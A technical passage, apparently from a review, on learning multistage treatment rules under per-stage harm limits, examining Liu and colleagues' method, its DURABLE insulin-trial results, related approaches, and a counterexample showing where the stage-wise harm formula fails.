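As the cut-off passes 60, all of group 1 loses strong treatment at once, and expected harm drops from 0.067 to 0.033. Ranking groups by benefit per unit of added harm also no longer identifies the best policy. Without a lottery, the best policy gives strong treatment to groups 2 and 3, which brings expected harm to exactly 0.05 and adds 1.67 units of benefit. Group 1 gains three times as much per unit of added harm as group 3, but it is left out because treating all of it would exceed the remaining harm allowance.

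The theorem therefore assumes that the ratio $\delta_Q/\delta_R$ has a continuous density, so that no sizeable group of patients shares exactly the same ratio. Raising the cut-off then gradually takes patients off strong treatment, so expected harm falls without jumps and must equal the limit at some cut-off. The theorem also assumes that no sizeable group gets exactly the same benefit, or exactly the same harm, from both treatments.

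Suppose the gain in group 1 is spread evenly between 5 and 7 units, with 0.10 of added harm for everyone as before. The ratios of gain to added harm then run from 50 to 70, and a cut-off of 60 selects half of the group's patients without a lottery. These patients gain the most, 6.5 units on average, so the average added benefit rises from 2.33 to about 2.42.

The assumption is plausible when the history includes finely graded measurements such as weight and blood sugar, as it did in DURABLE. It fails when the history is just a few yes-or-no answers. It also fails in the original two-stage example, where all patients are alike. This is not a serious problem in practice, because a lottery at the cut-off solves it. Kalashnov and colleagues prove a version of the rule that includes a lottery, and show that if the ratio has a bounded density, the best policy is unique and needs no lottery.

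### The smallest and largest useful limits

The theorem covers limits strictly between $\tau_{t,\min}$, the lowest harm that any rule can achieve, and $\tau_{t,\max}$, the harm when every patient has the treatment with the higher average $Q_t$. With three groups, these are 0.02 and

$$0.02 + \frac{0.10 + 0.04 + 0.05}{3} \approx 0.083$$

A cut-off of zero leads to the larger value, and as the cut-off rises, expected harm falls toward the smaller one.

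Which treatment has the higher $Q_t$ depends on later stages, because $Q_t$ includes later benefit. In the example where mild treatment at stage 1 preserves the response to later treatment, mild treatment has the higher $Q_1$ for everyone, so the largest useful limit at stage 1 falls from 0.10 to 0.02. A limit of 0.06 would then have no effect, although it would look strict to someone who knew only that strong treatment has more immediate benefit and harms 10% of patients. So one cannot tell which limits will have an effect at an early stage until one has solved the later stages.

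### How the proof joins the stages

Finding the rule for one stage is not enough to show that working backward gives the best policy overall. Liu and colleagues also have to show that their last-stage rule is best whatever policy comes before it. They begin with arbitrary rules for the earlier stages and ask which rule is then best at stage $T$.

Under those earlier rules, both a patient's gain at stage $T$ and the added harm are multiplied by the weight for the earlier stages. The weight cancels when the gain is divided by the added harm, so the order of priority among histories stays the same. The earlier rules could still change the cut-off, because they affect how many patients arrive with each history and therefore how quickly strong treatment uses up the allowance. Liu and colleagues rule this out with the equation that replaces the product of weights with a single weight. If expected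 harm at stage $T$ is the same under any earlier rules, the same cut-off meets the limit under all of them.

They then hold the last-stage rule fixed, apply the same argument to stage $T-1$, and continue back to stage 1. An error in the equation would not change the order of priority at each stage, but it might change the cut-off. Expected harm could then be above or below the limit, which Liu and colleagues say can also happen when the acute-risk assumption is false.

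Under a budget for total harm, the acute-risk assumption would not be enough to separate the stages, because any harm at stage 1 leaves less of the budget for stage 2. In their paper on cumulative risk, Liu and colleagues therefore have to find a single penalty per unit of risk for the whole sequence, whereas with separate limits each stage has its own penalty.

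## How are treatment rules with harm limits learned, and how well do they work?

The best rule at each stage gives strong treatment to the patients who gain most per unit of added harm, but nobody knows those ratios in advance. One could estimate each patient's benefit and added harm and divide the first by the second, though errors in either estimate would carry over to the rule. Liu and colleagues instead search for the rule directly, by giving each patient history $H_t$ a score $f_t(H_t)$ and recommending strong treatment when the score is positive and mild treatment when it is negative. The treatment a trial patient received, $A_t$, is coded as 1 for strong and −1 for mild, so the margin $A_t f_t(H_t)$ is positive when that treatment matches the rule.

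### Replacing yes-or-no decisions

Only patients with a positive margin count toward a rule's estimated benefit and harm. A small change in the scores therefore either leaves the estimates unchanged or moves a patient's whole result into or out of the average, so there is no slope to follow toward a better rule. There are also $2^{400}$ ways to divide 400 patients between two treatments, too many to check one by one. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

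Liu and colleagues replace the jumps with two functions of the margin $x$. For benefit they use the hinge loss, $\phi(x) = \max(1 - x,\, 0)$. For harm they use the shifted ramp loss:

$$\psi(x,\eta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ (x+\eta)/\eta & \text{if } -\eta < x < 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } x \le -\eta \end{cases}$$

The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the width of the slope. With $\eta = 0.1$, the two functions take these values:

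| Margin | Does the treatment match the rule? | Hinge loss | Share of the patient's harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.8 | 1 |
| −0.05 | No | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | No | 1.5 | 0 |

The search minimizes the total hinge loss, weighting each patient's loss by the benefit observed. Patients who did well therefore have a strong influence on the rule, making it more likely to recommend the treatment they received. This is a weighted version of the support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups.

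The hinge loss is unbounded, so it would be a poor way to count harm. The ramp never counts a patient's harm more than once, but it overstates the total because it counts part of the harm of patients who narrowly fail to match the rule. A rule that meets the limit on this measure therefore also meets the original limit in the same data, provided every harm score is positive. Adding the same constant to all the scores and to the limit can ensure this. A smaller $\eta$ reduces the overstatement.

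Liu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the shape of the scores, the smoothed problem has the same solution as the original for any $\eta$ up to 1. This property, called Fisher consistency, holds under the four assumptions and the continuity conditions. With a few hundred patients, however, the choice of $\eta$ affects the rule.

### From the last stage to the first

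Because the algorithm works backward, at each earlier stage it must estimate how much patients would have benefited later if they had followed the rules already learned. The simplest approach is to use only the patients whose later treatments happened to match those rules. But if a fair coin toss decides every treatment, this excludes about half of the remaining patients at each later stage, so a four-stage trial would have only about one in eight patients left for learning the first rule.

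To keep all patients in the analysis, Liu and colleagues predict the later benefit of those who did not match. A crude model can make these predictions, because their errors do not bias the rule in a large trial with known treatment probabilities. Better predictions make the rule more stable.

The algorithm also compares each patient's benefit with the amount expected for someone with the same characteristics. Suppose a patient on strong treatment was expected to gain 5 units but gained only 3. The shortfall is evidence for mild treatment, so the algorithm relabels the patient as having had mild treatment and assigns a weight of 2.

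The harm limit still makes each stage's problem awkward, because the ramp bends both ways. It is, however, the difference between two functions that each bend only upward:

$$\psi(x,\eta) = \frac{\max(x+\eta,\,0) - \max(x,\,0)}{\eta}$$

The algorithm replaces the subtracted function with a straight line that touches it at the current solution. Ordinary software can solve the resulting problem exactly. The algorithm then draws a new line at the new solution and repeats. Because the line never lies above the function it replaces, each round never understates harm, and the limit holds throughout. The process can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the starting point matters. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from the rule that ignores harm. One run with 200 simulated patients took three to five minutes.

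### How quickly the errors shrink

A rule learned from $n$ patients can fall short of the best possible benefit, and it can exceed the harm limit. Liu and colleagues prove upper bounds on both errors. In the most favourable case, the bound on the benefit shortfall shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ and the bound on the excess harm in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the first bound takes eight times as many patients, and halving the second takes four times as many.

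These rates hold only if few patients are near the boundary where the recommendation changes. In a less favourable case, their formula has the shortfall in benefit shrinking at a rate of $n^{-1/5}$ at best, and at that rate halving it takes 32 times as many patients. This suggests that trials with a few hundred patients will give only a rough approximation to the best rule.

The benefit bound also gets worse with more stages. The rule for stage 1 depends on estimates of later benefit, which depend on later rules that contain errors. If a fair coin toss decides every treatment, the bound multiplies the error term by 10 for each further stage. Actual errors may grow more slowly, since the bound covers the worst case. Liu and colleagues report that their method still performed well in a four-stage simulation of sales promotions.

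The harm bound for a stage does not depend on the number of stages, because it is calculated from only the harm and the rule at that stage. Liu and colleagues note a drawback in long sequences, where the harm estimates stay fairly precise while the benefit estimates get worse, so the harm limits determine most of the decisions.

The bound also applies to harm calculated with a single weight per patient. If earlier treatments change later harm, the calculated harm can differ from the harm the whole policy causes, and a larger trial would not remove the difference.

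### Simulated trials

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated two-stage trials. Each patient has eight characteristics, two of which affect the results, and a fair coin toss decides each treatment. In setting I, benefit and harm are linear functions of the patient's history. In setting II, the best boundary between treatments at stage 2 is a circle. They learned rules from 200 or 400 patients, tested the rules on 20,000 new patients, and repeated this 600 times.

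The table below gives median results for 400 patients and a harm limit of 1.4 at each stage, with $\eta = 0.02$. The comparison is an existing method that maximizes benefit and ignores harm. The scores are linear in setting I and curved in setting II.

| Setting | Method | Total benefit | Harm at stage 1 | Harm at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Limits of 1.4 | 2.306 | 1.400 | 1.410 |
| I | No limits | 3.257 | 2.678 | 2.149 |
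| II | Limits of 1.4 | 3.069 | 1.329 | 1.403 |
| II | No limits | 5.188 | 2.839 | 3.018 |

In setting I, the limits reduce harm at stage 1 by 48% and total benefit by 29%. In setting II, they reduce total benefit by 41%. The figure of 3.018 comes from patients whose first treatment was still assigned at random, but the equations for setting II give a harm of about 5 for patients who follow both rules.

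Median harm close to 1.4 shows that the harm of the learned rules is centered near the limit, but it also means that about half of the rules exceed it. At stage 1 in setting I, half of the 600 rules had a harm more than 0.053 above or below the median. A hospital that needed to keep harm below 1.4 would therefore have to set a lower limit when learning the rule. A larger $\eta$ has a similar effect. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.1 in setting I reduced median harm at stage 1 from 1.400 to 1.357, and total benefit from 2.306 to 2.237.

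The shape of the scores also affects harm. In setting I, curved scores led to underestimates of harm in the training data, so the learned rules tended to exceed the limit somewhat on new patients. In setting II, linear scores could not follow the circular boundary. With $\eta = 0.1$, they led to a median harm of 0.980 at stage 2, well below the limit, and the results varied widely from run to run.

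Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler method that keeps the harm limits but ignores how the first treatment changes the value of the second. In setting I it did almost as well, with a benefit of 2.224. In setting II, where strong treatment at stage 1 makes strong treatment at stage 2 far more beneficial, it gave nearly everyone the milder treatment first, and its benefit was only 1.816. Planning ahead can therefore increase the benefit a great deal, depending on how closely the stages are linked.

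### The DURABLE trial

Patients in DURABLE started on either once-daily insulin glargine or a twice-daily insulin mix. At 24 weeks, 781 patients stayed on their first treatment, and the 579 who had missed their blood sugar target switched to a randomly assigned new one. Those switched from glargine got either the twice-daily mix or basal-bolus therapy, which combines long-acting insulin with fast-acting doses at meals. Those switched from the mix got either basal-bolus therapy or a different mix three times a day.

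Liu and colleagues learned rules from a random half of the patients, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 100 times. Benefit is the total fall in A1C, in percentage points. Harm is measured on their logarithmic scale of hypoglycaemia per four weeks, so a 10% fall in harm does not mean 10% fewer episodes. The figures are medians.

| Limit at stage 1 | Limit at stage 2 | Benefit | Harm at stage 1 | Harm at stage 2 |
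|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.713 | 1.040 | 0.347 |
| 1.005 | None | 1.620 | 0.922 | 0.347 |
| 0.948 | None | 1.605 | 0.832 | 0.347 |
| 0.893 | None | 1.598 | 0.832 | 0.347 |
| 1.005 | 0.334 | 1.547 | 0.929 | 0.311 |
| 0.948 | 0.334 | 1.520 | 0.874 | 0.311 |
| 0.893 | 0.334 | 1.471 | 0.844 | 0.311 |

The strictest limits lower benefit by 14% compared with no limits, and lower harm by 19% at stage 1 and 10% at stage 2. All the limits are within about 6% of the average harm in the trial, so the results show that the method can meet a chosen limit, but not that the limit is medically sensible.

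The limit at stage 2 loses more benefit per unit of harm avoided than the limit at stage 1. A limit of 1.005 at stage 1 reduces benefit by 0.093 and harm by 0.118, a loss of about 0.8 units of benefit per unit of harm avoided. Adding the limit at stage 2 reduces benefit by a further 0.073 and harm at that stage by 0.036, a loss of about 2 units per unit of harm avoided. The stage 2 harm figure covers only the 43% of patients who got a new treatment, and averaged over all patients, the loss is nearly 5 units. The efficiency objection applies to these data, since tightening the limit at stage 1 instead would probably have avoided more harm for the same loss of benefit. These ratios are rough because the differences are no larger than the typical variation between random splits.

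### How the recommendations changed

Without harm limits, the learned rules assigned everyone to the twice-daily mix first, then switched those who missed the target to the three-times-daily mix. With a harm limit at stage 2, the rules assigned basal-bolus therapy to everyone who missed the target.

That complete switch lowered harm at stage 2 from 0.347 to 0.311, which was more than needed to meet the limit of 0.334. If harm changes in proportion to the share of patients switched, about 60% of patients could have kept the more effective treatment. Perhaps the data did not clearly show which patients were at higher risk, in which case a rule that cannot assign treatments at random has to treat them all alike.

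At stage 1, the rules did assign different treatments to different patients. With a limit of 1.005 at stage 1 and none at stage 2, they started 50.7% of patients on the twice-daily mix and the rest on glargine. The share on the mix was 62.7% among patients with a starting A1C between 7% and 8%, but 46.3% among those between 9% and 10%. It also fell as body mass index rose, from 59.3% to 51.3%.

Liu and colleagues explain that intensive insulin causes more hypoglycaemia in less healthy patients, and that the pattern agrees with guidance to adapt treatment to the patient's condition. However, patients with a high A1C have the most to gain from lowering it. The rule makes sense for them only if their extra risk is large compared with their extra benefit, and this cannot be judged from the percentages alone.

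In DURABLE, the simpler method that ignores the link between stages did about as well as the full method. Under the strictest limits, its benefit was 1.460, compared with 1.471 for the full method, and with no limit at stage 2 it did very slightly better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many patients who never needed a second treatment. DURABLE is therefore a weak test of planning ahead, though it does test whether a method keeps harm within a limit.

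The harm data do not fit the stages exactly, because for the 781 patients who stayed on their first treatment, stage 1 harm covers all 48 weeks, scaled down to 24. Nobody has treated patients according to these rules, so the results are estimates from patients whose randomly assigned treatments happened to match the rules.

### Learning under a total budget

In their paper on cumulative risk, Liu and colleagues give harm a single penalty weight, then learn the rules either backward from the last stage or for all stages at once. For the second approach, they developed a multistage version of the ramp loss, which Liu, Wang and Zeng (2025) explain in *Simultaneous Feature Selection for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens*. A patient's results count toward a policy only if the treatment matches the policy at every stage, so the method uses the smallest of the patient's margins, with values below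 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1.

If the margins are 0.8 and 0.3, the patient counts as 0.3. If either margin is negative, the patient counts as 0. Improving one stage's rule then affects the rules for all the other stages, which avoids the build-up of errors that comes from learning backward. However, patients who depart from the policy at any stage contribute little, and there are more of them when there are more stages.

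Lei and Qu also set budgets for total harm, but they aim to raise a chosen percentile of benefit instead of the average. If they choose the 10th percentile, for example, the policy should improve the result that 90% of patients exceed. They compare three versions of their method: one that ignores harm, one with a budget for each side effect, and one that subtracts a penalty for harm. In the penalty version, half the maximum harm receives only about 27% of the full penalty.

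In the simulations with two treatments, the budget version reduced average harm from 0.812 to 0.681 when the target was the 10th percentile, while the penalty version reduced it only to 0.791. But the budget version stayed within its budgets in only 11% to 21% of runs with two treatments and 10% to 16% with four, depending on the side effect and the percentile.

One likely reason is that the method enforces a budget by subtracting a multiple $\mu$ of the squared excess. Suppose each unit of excess harm adds $g$ units of benefit. The method then maximizes $gx - \mu x^2$ over the excess $x$, and the best choice is

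$$x = \frac{g}{2\mu}$$

The excess is small when $\mu$ is large, but never zero. Lei and Qu's algorithm raises $\mu$, up to a cap, when the excess is too big. They prove that the excess approaches zero as the amount of data and the penalties grow, but they learned these rules from 500 patients.

The budget version did not reliably reduce harm in real data either. Lei and Qu used records of 3,683 courses of treatment for depression, with four classes of antidepressant and 12 kinds of side effect. At the 10th percentile, average harm was 0.293 under the budget version and 0.164 under the version that ignored harm, and the budget version also did worse on symptoms. The penalty version had the lowest harm in the depression data, at about 0.15. In records of intensive care patients with sepsis, the budget version had the highest harm of the three versions at the 75th percentile and the lowest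 at the 90th.

### A limit for each patient

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Restricted Outcome Learning for Individualized Treatment Regimes of Schizophrenia*, limit each patient's expected harm, added up over all stages. They used data on 634 patients from CATIE, a trial of antipsychotic drugs, many of which cause weight gain. Among patients on the newer drugs, 55% gained weight, and 20% of those gained at least 15 pounds. Zhu and colleagues set each patient's limit at 15 pounds over two stages. They learn the rules for both stages at once because, in their view, working backward from the last stage cannot handle a limit on the total. Liu and colleagues can work backward under a limit on average harm because they first turn that limit into a penalty for harm.

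Their method predicts each patient's weight gain at a stage from the patient's history and current treatment. They note that this works if the effect of treatment on harm is "instantaneous", meaning that a treatment affects harm only at its own stage. This is essentially the acute-risk assumption, although the limit is on total harm. The assumption may be doubtful for body weight, because if a patient gains weight on one drug and loses it after switching to another at stage 2, the first drug has affected the weight change at stage 2.

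Zhu and colleagues' method had the lowest share of patients who gained more than 15 pounds, 13.7% compared with 17.7% to 19.8% for three other methods. Some patients still gained more than 15 pounds because the limit applies to predicted gain, and actual gains vary. The method also had the highest average improvement in symptoms, 12.5 points compared with at most 9.9 for the others. But the median improvement was 7.5 to 7.9 points for all four methods, so the higher average probably reflects large improvements in a minority of patients. For patients who never changed drugs, Zhu and colleagues created a second stage by splitting the first treatment period in half, so many of the two-stage histories contain only one real decision.

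The comparison with one of the three other methods comes closest to testing stage limits against a different kind of limit. Zhu and colleagues used the 2018 method of Wang, Fu and Zeng, which limits average harm at a single decision, and ran it at each stage with half of the total limit. In a simulation with a total limit of 3.5, 15.0% of patients exceeded 3.5 under these stage limits, compared with 2.1% under the individual limit. Benefit was also higher under the individual limit, at 2.99 compared with 2.74.

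We can learn little about stage limits from this comparison. The simulation's equations imply that the best rule without any limit has an average harm of about 1.17 at each stage, so the stage limit of 1.75 does not constrain it. The comparison also changes two things at once, because one method limits the average harm across patients at each stage, while the other limits each patient's total harm.

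### Limiting the chance of a large total

A limit on expected harm, even for each patient, does not determine how often the actual total will be high. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, limit the probability that the total exceeds a budget. In their experiments, several strategies had an average total within the budget but more than a one-in-five chance of exceeding it.

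This kind of limit cannot be broken down by stage. Suppose half of the patients are harmed at stage 1 and half at stage 2. The chance of two harms is 50% if the same patients are harmed both times, 25% if the harms are independent, and zero if they always fall on different patients. The stage averages are the same in all three cases and add up to one expected harm per patient, so one has to look at whole courses of treatment.

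Kim and Jang do this by choosing from a fixed list of strategies and estimating the full distribution of cost for each. Their guarantee weakens only slowly as the list grows, but the method cannot find strategies outside the list.

### Comparisons nobody has made

No study appears to have used the same patients and the same measure of harm to compare stage limits, a total budget, limits for each patient and a rising penalty. Liu and colleagues compare their stage limits with no limits and with the simpler method that ignores the link between stages. The earlier methods that Lei and Qu compare against all ignore harm. When reported harm is lower for one method than another, the difference may come from the kind of limit, how the rule was learned, or how strict the limit was.

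The most important missing comparison is between separate limits and a total budget of the same size. The statisticians who developed the stage limits also have a method for a total budget, and could run both on DURABLE. They would have to average stage 2 harm over all 1,360 patients, including those who kept their first treatment, so that the two stage limits add up to the budget. The difference between the two results would estimate how much benefit these patients lose under separate limits.

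## When does solving each stage separately fail?

Working backward one stage at a time requires calculating the harm at each stage without knowing the rules for earlier stages. Liu and colleagues rely on the acute-risk assumption for this. The assumption rules out earlier treatment directly causing later harm, but it allows earlier treatment to change who reaches the later stage and with what history. Either effect can make the calculation wrong.

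### A rule that depends on earlier treatment

Suppose a fair coin toss decides every treatment in a two-stage trial. At stage 2, strong treatment always harms the patient and mild treatment never does, whatever happened at stage 1. The acute-risk assumption therefore holds exactly. Now take a stage 2 rule that gives strong treatment to patients who had it at stage 1, and mild treatment to everyone else. With 1,000 patients, the trial would look like this:

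| Treatment at stage 1 | Treatment at stage 2 | Patients | Harmed at stage 2 | Second treatment matches the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 250 | 250 | Yes |
| Strong | Mild | 250 | 0 | No |
| Mild | Strong | 250 | 250 | No |
| Mild | Mild | 250 | 0 | Yes |

Liu and colleagues' formula uses the 500 patients whose second treatment matches the rule and counts each of them twice. That gives 500 harmed patients per 1,000, or an expected harm of 0.5.

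But if the policy gives everyone strong treatment at stage 1, everyone arrives at stage 2 with a history that leads to strong treatment again, and the expected harm is 1. If it starts everyone on mild treatment, the expected harm is 0. The formula gives 0.5 in both cases, so a policy that harms every patient would satisfy a limit of 0.5.

The longer formula, which uses the treatment at both stages, gives the right answer. If the policy starts everyone on strong treatment, only the 250 patients who had strong treatment twice match it. Each counts four times, for a total of 1,000 harmed patients.

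### Where the proof goes wrong

This objection does not come from a published source, but one can check it against the paper's own definitions. In Appendix A.1.1, Liu and colleagues derive their formula in four steps. The third, equality (iii), is

$$E[R_t(D_1, \dots, D_t)] = E[R_t(D_t)]$$

They justify it by the acute-risk assumption, which concerns fixed treatments: a given patient who has strong treatment at stage 2 would suffer the same harm there after either first treatment. But $D_t$ is a rule, and the treatment it picks depends on the history. With two stages, the expressions inside the two averages are

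$$R_2\big(D_2(H_2(D_1))\big) \quad\text{and}\quad R_2\big(D_2(H_2)\big)$$

where $H_2(D_1)$ is the history a patient would have under the policy, and $H_2$ is the history the patient had in the trial. The assumption lets us ignore $D_1$ as a direct cause of harm, but $D_1$ still affects the history and so the choice of treatment. Wang and Tom keep this dependence in their definition of a regime, where each rule applies to the condition a patient would be in after the regime's earlier treatments.

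If the assumption also required that earlier treatment not change the harm under a rule, the step would hold, but only because the assumption would already include the conclusion. This broader assumption would also exclude many ordinary policies, since the purpose of a treatment sequence is to adjust treatment to earlier results. In DURABLE, for example, the history at stage 2 included the first treatment and the number of hypoglycaemic episodes so far.

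The error has an upper bound if harm is never negative. With fair coin tosses, the longer formula multiplies each patient's contribution by either 0 or 2 for every earlier stage. The true harm is therefore at most twice the calculated harm at stage 2 and at most four times at stage 3, and the counterexample reaches this bound.

### The best rules can break the limit too

Rules chosen to maximize benefit can have the same problem as the arbitrary rule in the counterexample, as a small change to the original two-stage example shows. Suppose strong treatment at stage 2 adds 4 units of benefit for patients who also had it at stage 1, and 1 unit for the others. The chance of harm is still 0.10 with strong treatment and 0.02 with mild. Stage 2 has a harm limit of 0.06, and stage 1 has no limit.

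Half of the trial patients arrive at stage 2 after strong treatment. They gain the most from having it again, so the best stage 2 rule gives it only to them. The average harm in the trial is then exactly 0.06. The procedure next moves back to stage 1, where a patient can expect 5 + 5 = 10 units in total after starting on strong treatment and only 2 after starting on mild. It therefore starts everyone on strong treatment and gives it to them again at stage 2, where the expected harm is 0.10.

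### A recalculation of the second simulation

The same thing happens in setting II of Liu and colleagues' simulations. Treatments are coded as 1 for strong and −1 for mild, and harm at stage 2 is

$$R_2 = 1 + A_2(2A_1 + 2) + \text{noise}$$

The first treatment, $A_1$, appears in this equation, so the simulation does not satisfy the acute-risk assumption. After strong treatment at stage 1, average harm at stage 2 is 5 with strong treatment and −3 with mild treatment (the harm score can be negative). After mild treatment at stage 1, average harm at stage 2 is 1 with either treatment.

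Without limits, strong treatment at both stages is best for everyone under the equations for benefit. Patients treated this way have an average harm of 5 at stage 2. The reported 3.018 is lower because it averages over the trial's random first treatments, after which half of the patients have a harm of 5 and half have a harm of 1.

However, the reported total benefit is 5.188, which fits patients who receive strong treatment at both stages, for whom the equations give 5.2. The benefit and the stage 2 harm in the same row of results therefore apply to different groups of patients.

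The limits of 1.4 do not prevent this. We can work out the rules that the procedure would find with unlimited data:

1. At stage 2, the patients who started on mild treatment have an average harm of 1. For the trial average to be 1.4, the others must average 1.8, so the rule gives strong treatment to 60% of them.
2. At stage 1, strong treatment followed by mild brings little benefit, so the rule starts patients on strong treatment only if they will have it again. The stage 1 limit allows this for about 44% of patients.
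3. Under the whole policy, that 44% have a harm of 5 at stage 2 and the rest have a harm of 1. The average is about 2.8, twice the limit.

The rules learned from 400 patients only approximate these, so their harm may differ. The reported median of 1.403 doesn't show whether it does, because it also appears to be an average over random first treatments.

The DURABLE results appear to come from the same calculation. Estimated harm at stage 2 is the same whatever the limit at stage 1, even though a stage 1 limit of 1.005 cut the share of patients starting on the twice-daily mix from all to about half. That change would normally affect who reaches stage 2 and which treatments they can have there, since the options depended on the first insulin.

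The published figures don't show how far the true harm differs. Someone with the data could estimate it with the longer formula, but the estimate would be imprecise. About 290 patients in each test half went through stage 2, and only roughly a quarter of them would match a given policy at both stages.

### Repairs and their costs

In the modified two-stage example, the three methods below lead to different policies:

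| Method | Total benefit | Harm at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve each stage separately, using trial averages | 10 | 0.10 |
| Solve both stages together | 8 | 0.06 |
| Apply a history-specific limit of 0.06 at stage 2 | 6 | 0.02 |

**History-specific limits** don't require an acute-risk assumption. They apply to the average harm among patients with history $h$ who receive treatment $a$. Because $h$ includes all earlier treatments, this average already includes their lasting effects. Each limit only removes some treatment options after one history, so ordinary backward induction still works.

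In the example, solving each stage separately gives 2 fewer units of benefit than solving both together. The method also requires a reliable estimate of harm for each history. After some histories, there may be no treatment that meets the limit, so the earlier rules have to avoid leading patients to those histories.

**A fixed reference population** makes the short formula correct by definition. For example, a regulator could require average harm at stage 2 to stay below 0.06 in a population where half of the patients started on each treatment. This is a clear test of a stage 2 rule, but it does not limit harm among the patients who actually receive treatment, so the policy with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 0.10 would pass.

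It also does not fully separate the stages, because the best stage 2 rule still depends on the stage 1 rule. Suppose strong treatment at stage 2 adds 2 units of benefit for everyone, as in the original example, and everyone will start on strong treatment. Someone planning both stages together can reserve strong treatment at stage 2 for patients who started on it, who make up half of the reference population but all of the actual patients. The total benefit is then 8, compared with 7 if a lottery gives strong treatment at stage 2 to half of the patients regardless of their history.

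The choice of population can also matter at stage 1. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a linear program that takes the starting population as an input, so a different population can change both the best policy and the benefit given up for each unit of risk avoided.

**Rules that ignore the effects of earlier treatment** also make the formula correct, as long as the acute-risk assumption holds. Such a rule could use a patient's age or weight at the start, but not the first treatment or the response to it. Suppose the modified example also has a limit of 0.06 at stage 1, so that half of the patients start on strong treatment. Giving those same patients strong treatment at stage 2 gives a total benefit of 6. If the stage 2 rule can't use the first treatment, it has to choose half of the patients at random, and the total benefit falls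 to 5.25. A doctor under this restriction also couldn't consider a severe hypoglycaemic episode at stage 1 when choosing the stage 2 treatment.

**Solving all stages together** keeps the original stage limits and requires neither the acute-risk assumption nor a restriction on the rules. If there are few enough possible situations, a linear program can do it. Let $d_t(s,a)$ be the share of patients who are in situation $s$ at stage $t$ and receive treatment $a$. These shares have to be consistent from one stage to the next:

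$$\sum_a d_{t+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, d_t(s,a)$$

The left side is the share of patients in situation $s'$ at the next stage, and the right side adds up the shares that arrive there by each route. The short formula leaves out this link between stages. Each stage's harm limit adds one linear constraint. For problems without harm limits, *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) proves that every near-optimal solution to the linear program gives an equally good policy, and vice versa.

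*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) studies a similar problem, in which decisions must be fair to different groups at every step and also change the population at the next step. Its algorithms have guarantees on both reward and fairness, but only for problems small enough to list every situation in a table. DURABLE has far too many possible histories for this. Lei and Qu avoid the table by learning both rules together from patients whose treatments match the policy at both stages, which leaves fewer patients to learn from.

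Another option is to penalize harm at each stage and use ordinary backward induction for each history. One then calculates the harm of the whole policy, adjusts the penalties, and repeats until the policy meets every limit. In the modified example, the penalty at stage 2 is 4 / 0.08 = 50 per unit of harm, and a lottery gives strong treatment to half of the patients. One must find the penalties together because a change at stage 1 affects which patients reach stage 2.

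### Harm that accumulates

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the acute-risk assumption can fail, and give an example in which harm at each stage is the number of highly toxic treatments a patient has received so far. If a four-stage trial assigns the toxic treatment by a fair coin toss each time, patients arrive at stage 4 having received it 1.5 times on average. The short formula therefore gives a stage 4 count of at least 1.5 for any policy, even one that never uses the toxic treatment. For a policy that always uses it, the formula gives 2.5, although the true count is 4. No policy would appear to meet a limit of 1, and every policy would appear to meet a limit of 3.

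We could count only the toxic treatment given at the current stage, which satisfies the assumption. But a limit on the number of toxic treatments received so far is then a total budget for all the stages up to that point, so the stages are linked again. A cap for each patient is easier to apply because the doctor just keeps a count and stops using the toxic treatment when the patient reaches the cap.

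Drugs that stay in the body have a similar effect. The US Food and Drug Administration recently approved insulin icodec, a once-weekly injection for type 2 diabetes, according to *A paradigm shift in diabetes care*. *Insulin icodec* cites a study of 12 patients in which the drug's average half-life was 196 hours. If a constant fraction of the drug leaves the body each hour, about 55% of a dose remains after a week. After many equal weekly doses, a patient has about 2.2 doses in the body just after an injection and 1.2 just before the next. If the doctor skips that next injection, the patient still has more of the drug in the body at that point than just after the first injection.

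If each week is a stage, hypoglycaemia in one week depends on the doses in several earlier weeks, so the acute-risk assumption fails. With 24-week stages like those in DURABLE, doses from the previous stage would mostly affect the first month of the new one. Whether the assumption is reasonable can therefore depend on the length of a stage as well as on the drug.

A drug's persistence is a problem for the calculation, but it does not necessarily make the drug harder to use safely. In *Once-weekly administration of insulin in the real-world management of type 2 diabetes*, no expert on the panel agreed that weekly insulin makes hypoglycaemia more challenging to manage.

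### Adding past exposure to the history

One response is to record past exposure, such as the amount of drug still in the body, as part of the patient's history. *PK/PD-integrated Bayesian platform design for phase II dose regimen optimization* (2026) does this in a model for drug trials. The model divides the risk of side effects into an acute part, which depends on exposure after the first dose and declines over time, and a cumulative part, which depends on exposure that builds up from the second dose onward.

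*Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (Hiremath, 2026) uses two records of past harm in simulations of how harmful content spreads through a network. The first fades with time. The second grows when the first passes a threshold and, in the basic version, never shrinks.

A full record of exposure makes it possible to predict harm correctly for each history, which is enough for history-specific limits or for solving all stages together. It does not make the short formula valid, because earlier treatment still changes later harm, and the stage 2 rule now depends on something that earlier treatment directly controls, as in the counterexample. A longer record also increases the number of histories, by a factor of up to 16 when there are two treatments and the record covers the last four decisions.

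### Charging later harm to the decision that caused it

Another response is to count harm at the stage of the decision that caused it, even if it happens later. Suppose again that strong treatment at stage 1 adds 0.08 to the chance of harm at that stage and 0.04 at stage 2. If we charge both to stage 1, the harm attributed to each decision is

$$0.02 + 0.12\,p_1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.02 + 0.08\,p_2$$

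Each expression depends on only one decision, so the stages can be solved separately. With a limit of 0.06 at each stage, a third of the patients can have strong treatment at stage 1 and half at stage 2. The total benefit is about 4.33, compared with 4.5 when the limits apply to the harm that happens during each stage. Total expected harm is 0.12 in both cases.

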